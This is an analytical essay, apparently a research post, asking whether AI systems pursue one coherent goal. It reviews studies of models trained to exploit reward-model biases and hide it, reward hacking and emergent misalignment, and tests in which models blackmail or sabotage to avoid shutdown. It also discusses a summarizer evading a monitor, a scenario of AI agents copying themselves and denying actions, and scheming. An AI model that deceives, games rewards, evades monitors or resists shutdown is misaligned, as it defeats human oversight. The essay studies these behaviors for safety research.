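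The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The documents said, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and trained the model to favor the answers that exploited the most biases over those that exploited the fewest. They used 46 biases at this stage and held out five. They discarded examples in which a classifier found that one of the five had appeared or could have. A further stage taught the model not to admit that it was exploiting the biases, which matched another bias in the documents.

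The researchers tested this result with 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from training and the five held out. The model exploited both kinds more often after the second stage, and still did after it had learned concealment. A single goal would explain this well, because practice with the other biases made the model exploit the held-out ones more, even though it had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

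However, the model had read about those five in the documents. It may have learned many separate quirks, along with a description that links them all to the same supposed study of reward models, so that strengthening some quirks would have strengthened the rest. Similarly, someone who practices a few features of a Scottish accent may find that the others come more easily, without having a single goal that all the features serve.

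Testing the model on a bias it has not seen in training would help to separate the two accounts. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor some feature, such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. Other versions attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model whose goal is to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. In the Haiku model from the original experiment, the difference in how often the model followed reward models' preferences and other people's grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama results therefore fit "many quirks plus a description" about as well as "one goal".

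The researchers also examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model put population figures in parentheses, added needless decimal places, recommended movies or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign of a common mechanism. But a feature can be active during all these biases without causing them, and in the ordinary Llama model the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. Switching the feature off and checking whether every bias weakened would be a better test.

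The spillover also depended on the training method. When the researchers had the model imitate only the best answers, instead of learning from the contrast between better and worse ones, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out biases less than before. They suggest that their filter missed some answers that could have used a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out. Learning from the contrast wouldn't, because the worse answers usually left it out too. If that is right, the negative spillover came from flaws in the data and is little evidence about the model's aims.

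Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a test that Apollo Research and OpenAI devised. Researchers take copies of a model from different points in reinforcement learning and use documents to teach each copy what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as users or the law. They then track whom each copy tries to please. If a model's goal is to please its grader, one new belief about what the grader likes should change many of its tendencies at once. vigji ran the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had found. The result shows that a model can fail the test, though it isn't evidence about other models.

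New tendencies should also appear without prompting. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some ways of cheating at coding problems and testing them on others. Qwen models cheated more in the new ways only when explicitly asked to, whereas GPT-OSS models did so even when not asked. The Qwen result looks like a skill that carried over, while the GPT-OSS result is better evidence of an aim.

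A persistent training process can look like a persistent goal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model to resist the exploits already found, then starting a new training run against it. The new run produced mostly different exploits. No one model had switched from the old exploits to the new ones, and a single desire for high scores is not needed to explain the substitution, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

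Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, found a closer link between tendencies within single models. When a monitor detected cheating, they confined what the model learned from it to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The detected and undetected cheats must have relied on some of the same parameters, though the method itself may have helped cause this overlap.

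### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on code with security holes could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this broad misbehavior largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Since the code was the same, the effect seems to have depended on its stated purpose.

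A leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that narrow training on bad behavior makes the unpleasant characters more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data involve the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before the narrow training starts. Removing them from the activity throughout training reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without the narrow training made it misbehave up to 45.4 percent of the time.

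Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open models, but the effects involved several features, related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters that evade safety rules. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62 percent of its answers, or bring a misbehaving model nearly back to normal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise conclude that later training reuses functions neurons acquired earlier.

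This is the kind of evidence the causal view needs, because researchers altered something inside the models and many tendencies changed with it, in both directions. But the tendencies may not share a goal. Someone in a foul mood may snap at the children, drive aggressively and leave the dishes in the sink, though these serve no common goal. A persona could unite a model's tendencies in the same way. Sarcasm, for example, isn't an outcome that would explain why a model writes insecure code. A persona may come with goals, but to establish that, the experiments would have to show that its tendencies favor some outcome and that the model finds new ways to bring it about.

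The tendencies don't all change equally, either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad "yet uneven" across test questions. They could partly predict how well a model would behave on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. So the unevenness isn't just noise, and it doesn't come from how someone sorted the questions afterwards. But it provides no obvious way to separate the tendencies that belong with insecure code from those that don't.

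*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, so its answers become erratic whichever character it is playing. This is the same problem as with the towel-folding robot. To the extent that the proposal is right, some of the spillover comes from this damage and isn't evidence of the model's goals.

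Tests can also miss spillover. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary data, or adding harmless training afterwards, can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training. An experimenter who used only the general tests would measure almost no spillover and wrongly conclude that the training had changed nothing else.

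### Two ways to stop a model from blackmailing

Developers would like good behavior to spread in the same way. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, calls this possibility "emergent alignment". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far it happens in Anthropic's models. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal or avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

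Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with answers in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

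They then trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI never had to act on a dilemma of its own in these conversations, yet the model improved just as much on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on near-copies.

So two courses of training made the same tendency equally rare but had different effects on the others. What else changes when a model stops blackmailing people depends on the training that stopped it. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, which is plausible given how much the near-copies improved once they included reasons. The advice may have changed the model's goals, while the near-copies mostly changed its behavior in one kind of scene. An observer who saw only the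 scores on the original tests couldn't tell which had happened.

Other results suggest that a model's tendencies divide more by type of situation than by purpose. Most of the safety training for earlier Claude models consisted of ordinary chats, and its effects did not carry over to tasks in which the model used tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A person who was honest in conversation but not when using tools would seem to have a peculiar set of habits rather than a commitment to honesty.

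Kutasov and colleagues found the advice conversations by trying many kinds of data, so the success of those conversations doesn't settle how far good behavior usually spreads. Training that has only narrow effects gives little support to the idea that a model's good conduct comes from one goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models from the inside, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

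Even when one change affects several tendencies, that doesn't establish that they serve a shared goal. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained to imitate example answers. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the examples. For small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, while dropping the prompts altogether did not. The two traits therefore have a common source, and one kind of change removes both, but it is implausible that they serve a common goal.

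### Reading a goal from the inside

Reading a model's goals directly, if possible, would be simpler than retraining it to find them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recover information from a network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe how Xu and Rivera trained probes on the activity of models that had received either sparse or dense feedback in training. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse feedback produces more goal-directed models, so a probe that could tell the two kinds apart would detect goal-directedness.

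Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, and that a goal need not be wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for cheese may internally register only that it is looking for something yellow. They also ran an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks that had each learned one of two simple tasks. Probes of the networks' raw weights identified the task no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't directly encode their goals.

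The experiment doesn't establish that much. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two kinds of network classify some points differently, one could tell them apart by running them on those points. The probes' failure shows that weights are hard to compare across networks. This is unsurprising, since rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Besides, Xu and Rivera's probes read activity, not weights. The general objection about different internal means is a good one against a universal goal detector, but it is weaker against altering one system and seeing what else in it changes, because this doesn't require any two systems to be alike.

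*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes differently, to test whether an agent acts sensibly given what it believes. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. Before each move, a probe decoded the model's internal map of the grid. The decoded map was blurry but usually put the goal square close to its real position. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available according to this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 percent were correct on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were.

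The real grid accounted for about 87 percent of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. The researchers attributed this to their method of reducing each blurry region to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, though more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to match a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text. Altering one layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. So a probe can read a map from activity that doesn't, on its own, control what the model does. The same could easily be true of a probe for goals.

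When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model also picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data. It might have a second goal of collecting keys, or it might have one goal and a mistaken belief that keys help. A test would be to train the model on grids in which keys never help, then check whether it still collected them in a game where reaching the exit earned nothing. But this training would alter the habit of collecting keys as well as the belief that they help.

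### What the observer still has to choose

Anyone who repeats these experiments with the same models, training and tests should get roughly the same numbers. An insurer and a technician would agree on how much the robot's window-shutting fell after its lessons about taps, whatever each wanted to know. But someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the spillovers into a count of goals, as with the links between the robot's routines.

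The observer has more freedom in choosing what to alter than in choosing a cut-off for Simon's method. Raising the cut-off could only split groups into smaller ones, but two alterations can produce groupings that overlap without either being a subdivision of the other. Suppose the planner watches the windows and the charger through one camera and the taps through another. Smearing the first camera's lens makes the planner worse with the windows and the charger but not with the taps, so the windows are grouped with the charger. Giving stray water less weight makes it worse with the windows and the taps but not with the charger, so the windows are grouped with the taps.

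It makes sense to ignore the camera because smearing it changes what the planner can find out, not what it is trying to achieve. The planner would still shut an open window if someone told it the window was open. But this reasoning requires separating a system's aims from its abilities, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing behavior and preferring simple explanations aren't enough to do that. The manufacturer can do it for the planner because its engineers know which part is the standard. For a trained network, researchers would first have to find the part that ranks outcomes, and they had hoped the test would help them find it.

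Another drawback of retraining is that the results depend on how a system learns as well as on its current goals. *Knowingly Wrong* mentions an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models become broadly misaligned because the broad solution is easier for the training algorithm to reach than the narrow one. A different algorithm might produce less spillover from the same starting model. Adjusting internal activity without retraining avoids this problem, so it tests the model's existing goals more directly.

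The case for treating a grouping as privileged is stronger if the grouping holds up under many different kinds of alteration, because it then depends less on which one the observer chose. The persona directions come closest to meeting this standard. Four kinds of data lead to them, removing them prevents the broad misbehavior, and adding them produces it. But when the researchers removed them from the updates to the model's weights instead of from its activity, the rate of misbehavior was still 26.6 percent.

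## Which system has the goal, and whether danger requires a single one

Researchers who retrain a language model and then check what else has changed assume that the model is what has the goals. But people usually use a model through conversation, where it plays a character and often has tools and a memory that its developers have added. The agent could be the model, the character, or the whole system including the tools and memory, and the number of goals can depend on which of these counts as the agent.

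### Where an agent ends

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) counts a system as goal-directed when it ends up in the same small set of states from many different starting points. For example, if a car reaches the same parking lot from anywhere in the city and in any traffic, the lot is its goal. A single journey wouldn't be enough to show that the car drives itself. The system's entropy falls because it could start in many states but can end in only a few.

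Samengo's main example is a gas in a box with two chambers and a hole between them. A tiny demon opens a door in the hole for molecules coming from the right and closes it to molecules coming from the left, so all the gas ends up on the left. If there are three molecules, each can start on either side, which gives 2³ = 8 starting arrangements, and all eight lead to the same final one. The gas behaves as if its goal were to shrink. But the demon's memory records where the molecules started, so it ends up in a different state for each arrangement. For the gas and the demon together, eight starting states lead to eight different final states. This larger system doesn't converge, so by Samengo's test it has no goal.

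Samengo compares observers to tailors who cut agents out of the world, and concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs. This conclusion is stronger than the example supports. An observer chooses whether to leave out the demon, but anyone who leaves it out will find that eight arrangements of the gas lead to one. Samengo also gives a reason to prefer some boundaries to others. If the demon sometimes stops working, an observer who assumes that "the gas wants to shrink" will make false predictions at those times.

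The test is also very easy to pass. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, seems to be enough, so a marble that always settles at the bottom of a bowl would probably pass.

The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a higher standard for groups. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three employees must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss.

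| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee 1** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Employee 2** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Employee 3** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They keep the raise if they vote only on the last question, but if they vote on the other three and accept what follows, they buy the device, although each of them would have voted against it. Pettit holds that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way, across questions and over time, is an agent in its own right.

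On this account, the group's own procedures make it one agent, regardless of who observes it. This also means we can't find a group's goals by adding up its members' goals. Twenty copies of a language model working on one project might be a single agent or twenty agents with similar instructions, depending on whether anything in the arrangement makes them notice and correct conflicting decisions.

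### What in a language model could have the goal

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews candidates for the "mind" of a language model, if it has one. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

The model itself, meaning its architecture and trained weights, is another candidate. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it because a model is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these have "quasi-desires". On this view, a user can go on talking to the same entity even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

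Jonathan Birch doubts that a subject persists through a conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses its earlier internal results. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token (a word or piece of a word), each of the eight "heads" in each of its 80 layers can draw on the 100 earlier tokens, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links. Each link carries a signal of 128 numbers. They conclude that the best existing candidate for the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation, so switching models introduces a new individual.

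The figure is good evidence against the claim that only the transcript connects the steps, but it doesn't show that any of the information is a goal, since much of it could concern grammar or who said what.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that the individual could be a persona, the character that a model plays, either within one conversation or across all of them. Developers can add a memory outside the model that lasts between conversations. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent's goals can be in the weights, the current context or this external memory. Replacing the model leaves most of the memory's contents in place but may change how the agent uses them.

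Perhaps none of these has goals of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models resemble photocopiers, which pass on information but can't create new content. To the objection that models write new text, they reply that new text can inherit its meaning from what people wrote. They think the idea has more trouble with cases in which a model seems to refer to something new. If the idea is right, a goal that appears in a model's text may be just a copy of somebody else's.

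Suppose, though, that language models do have goals, and that one model works for both sides in a dispute. In one conversation, it acts for an airline that wants to pay out as little as possible. In another, it acts for Carla, a passenger who wants a refund. Carla's assistant also has a file of notes from earlier conversations, in which she asked it to look for cheaper flights, and a tool that starts a search every morning.

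| What counts as the agent | Goals in this case | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Save the airline's money; get Carla's refund | Two, in conflict |
| Carla's refund conversation | Get the refund | One |
| The trained character | Help whoever it is working for | One |
| Carla's assistant, with its notes and tools | Get the refund; find cheaper flights | Two, compatible |

These answers don't contradict each other, because they count the goals of different systems. Once someone has said which system they mean, their count can be wrong. For example, if the goal of finding flights is only in the file of notes, then the assistant should stop looking for flights when Carla deletes the file, but still pursue the refund. If it keeps looking, the goal wasn't only in the notes.

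The trained character's one goal is to help whoever the model is working for, but that goal doesn't cover everything the weights can do. A user can ask the same model to play a villain who helps nobody, and the weights produce that behavior too.

Choosing a boundary settles which behavior needs explaining, but people can still disagree about how to group that behavior into goals. For example, someone could describe the last row of the table as the single goal of saving Carla money.

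### Choosing a boundary by its predictions

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a version of the prediction view to what ChatGPT wants. On their account, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, the system that has the beliefs and desires is one whose behavior we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of them, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole fails this test.

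In Carla's case, the test supports assigning the goal to the conversation rather than to the weights. "It wants the refund" predicts most of what happens in the conversation. Someone who knew only the weights would need to know whose side the model was on before predicting anything. The condition about slicing rules out treating each sentence as a separate agent with one tiny goal.

But if we draw boundaries wherever the behavior inside them is coherent, we can't also use the coherent agents we find as evidence that AI systems have coherent goals. A company's lawyers and salespeople might each look single-minded if we treated every department as a separate agent. It would be more interesting to learn how large a part of the system we can treat as one agent before our predictions get worse.

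It is also hard to tell whether a language model has a goal even within one conversation. Smith and colleagues note that a model's beliefs depend heavily on context, and that describing a situation to it may change its beliefs or only give it a role to play. If a model lies after someone asks it to play a con artist, the goal of deceiving could belong to the character, while the model is only following instructions. When a model only converses, observers also have no separate actions to compare with its statements. They can catch a person who falsely claims to have no money by watching that person go shopping, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, they can only compare one statement with another.

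Smith and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications. Another instance of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

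This example also has a boundary problem. The instance that made the decisions could have responded only to the tone of the summaries, with no information about nationality. The two instances together discriminated, but testing the deciding instance alone, on summaries someone else had written, might have found nothing wrong.

The law will need an answer for practical reasons. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets Claude speed up their home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, sends out some small Qwen agents and coordinates with Alexa. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and no instance of Claude will admit that it approved one of the connections.

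Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI agents are in this story. The original Claude and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the GPT modules could be separate agents or part of the same one. The number matters because a penalty deters an AI only if it interferes with the goal that AI was pursuing. A penalty that falls on some other AI gives the offender no reason to change.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, which people would own and AIs would run. An AI in charge of one would need its money and computing power, so it would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, the survivors should each pursue a coherent set of goals.

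This forecast about incentives may be too optimistic, since many human companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other. But a fine can change how such a company behaves, so the law may need less coherence than Arbel and colleagues hope for. The law's purposes explain why anyone is counting agents, but they don't determine whether a particular fine will work.

### Whether capable systems end up with one goal

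Some arguments about AI risk assume that developers who try to build very capable systems will inevitably get very coherent ones. Skeptics point out that people become capable and coherent in different ways. Someone who wants to become more capable might earn money, take courses and befriend powerful people. Becoming more coherent involves finding out what they really care about, so they might go for long walks or try new things, and may get very little done in the meantime.

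They also point to how people and language models learn. A child picks up inconsistent habits from other people years before it can examine them, and training does something similar to a model. A mind with limited time then has to choose between studying the world, which makes it more capable, and making its habits consistent.

One reply is that a system must act coherently to complete a task, even if its mind isn't coherent. Suppose an AI system spends five years designing a bridge and getting it built. It must direct thousands of actions in engineering, finance and local politics toward that result. A system that kept changing its aim would fail, so any system that succeeds will behave much like an agent whose goal is to build the bridge, though its weights could still contain many unrelated tendencies.

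This seems right to me, but it implies only that each long piece of work will look as though it has one goal. People worry about a broader conclusion, that everything a model does will serve the same goal. The model that works for both Carla and the airline could be relentless in both conversations, and its two sides would still have no reason to help each other. Somebody also assigned the goal in each case. A model that wanted to finish tasks in general would also look for new ones, or try to talk users into setting them.

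Another reply is that parts with different goals can gain by coordinating. Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as smaller, self-interested agents that bargain with each other. These agents have a reason to deal fairly, since one that breaks an agreement can expect others to break theirs with it later. Ngo's examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states, and people who still honor some of the wishes they had as children.

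A coalition like this can be efficient without having a single utility function. Suppose one part of an agent wants to spend the evening on research and the other on music, and each scores 1 if it gets its way and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the agent ranks its options by multiplying the two parts' expected scores:

- research for certain: 1 × 0 = 0
- music for certain: 0 × 1 = 0
- a fair coin toss between them: ½ × ½ = ¼

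The agent prefers the coin toss to getting either result for certain. No expected-utility maximizer could, because it would value the toss halfway between the two results. Yet the agent isn't wasting anything, since no other option would give one part a better chance without giving the other a worse one. Ngo was influenced by Scott Garrabrant's argument that such bargains needn't obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If he is right, pressure to avoid waste could produce an efficient coalition of parts with different goals instead of an agent with one goal.

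Ngo calls the idea speculative and raises some of the objections to it. The parts have to understand their situation well enough to bargain, which is plausible for a broad outlook on life but much less so for a habit. Nothing outside the agent enforces the agreements, and a later, wiser version of the agent may regret what an earlier one promised. If every part has a say in every decision, the agent may also get little done.

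If the idea works, it is not especially reassuring. The parts might have different goals for research and music but all seek more money and computing power. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI with many conflicting drives can't decide which of them are its real goals, so it builds a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for the original AI, and leaves the details for later. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how an agent could seek power before deciding how to use it.

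### Whether harm requires coherence

In the 2023 survey, smarter entities ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein took this to suggest that a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. One reader replied with a parody in which amoebas worry about people. The amoebas admit that they are often inconsistent and self-defeating, and find that creatures become less coherent as they become smarter. They conclude that humans, who are much smarter, are unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. But people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without knowing the amoebas are there.

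The parody shows that greater coherence doesn't protect the weak from the strong. An argument that incoherence makes powerful AI safe would have to show that coherence falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in power, and the survey's rankings can't show that. But Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion was about the single-minded pursuit of a wrong goal, and the parody describes a different kind of disaster. The difference affects which precautions would help. A better drain cover could keep accidentally spilled bleach away from the amoebas, but somebody who wants them dead might try to get around it.

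The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, distinguishes two ways a system could pursue goals. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so the same machinery would pursue a different goal if one were swapped in. In a messy system, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a cookie without having decided to.

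Whether a system is clean or messy is a separate question from whether it has one goal or several. The planner that keeps the house dry would still be clean if the engineers gave it a standard with forty unrelated terms, and a messy system could have habits that all happen to serve one end.

Carlsmith holds that a messy agent can still seek power, and cites humans as evidence. Messiness may matter more for *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to stop behaving well when the plan requires it, so its good behavior can't be pure habit. Carlsmith therefore sees some reason to think that scheming needs cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does.

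Messiness could also make it harder for an AI to pretend. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. If AIs' values and abilities are mixed together in the same way, an AI that only pretends to care about its training tasks may do worse at them than one that does care, so training would tend to favor the one that cares. Carlsmith adds that AIs could differ from people in this way, and that plenty of people, such as spies, do well in jobs they despise.

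Arguments about AI risk differ in how much coherence they require of a system. A system can cause an accident with hardly any. To seek power, it has to plan, but a coalition or a messy system might do that as well as one with a single goal. Scheming requires a plan that lasts through training and controls most of what the system does in the meantime, though that plan could serve several goals.

### What an observer can still claim

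If the observer view is right, no single grouping of an AI system's tendencies is the correct one, but claims about how the system behaves in particular situations can still be true. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of Kutasov and colleagues' original tests, however anyone counts its goals. Researchers also don't need to count a system's goals to test whether it will resist an operator's attempt to shut it down.

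Predictions based on "its goal is X" are less reliable in situations unlike any that researchers have tested. Suppose Carla's assistant has argued politely for fifty refunds. If its goal is to get refunds, it might forge a receipt when that would work, but it won't if its goal is to get refunds honestly. Both descriptions fit the fifty cases, and calling one of them "its goal" adds no evidence about the next case.

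The support has to come from other evidence. The developer could set up disputes in which a forged receipt would succeed and nobody seems to be checking. Researchers could look for whatever makes the assistant persist after a refusal, and see whether strengthening it also makes the assistant dishonest. Finding that training rewarded honesty in very different tasks would also be some evidence. Someone who believes that one grouping is privileged would need the same kinds of evidence to identify it.

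The choice of system boundary also needs support. If the developer tests the bare model and finds that it never forges anything, Carla can't assume the same about her assistant, because the assistant's notes may contain an instruction from last spring to get her money back by any means. Testing the assistant wouldn't establish how the airline's agent behaves either, even though both use the same weights.

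Carlsmith describes a cautious position on which saying that a model has goals means only that it is a policy that earns high reward in training. People who take this position avoid unsupported inferences about how a model will behave in new situations, but they have no more reason to predict that it will behave well than badly.
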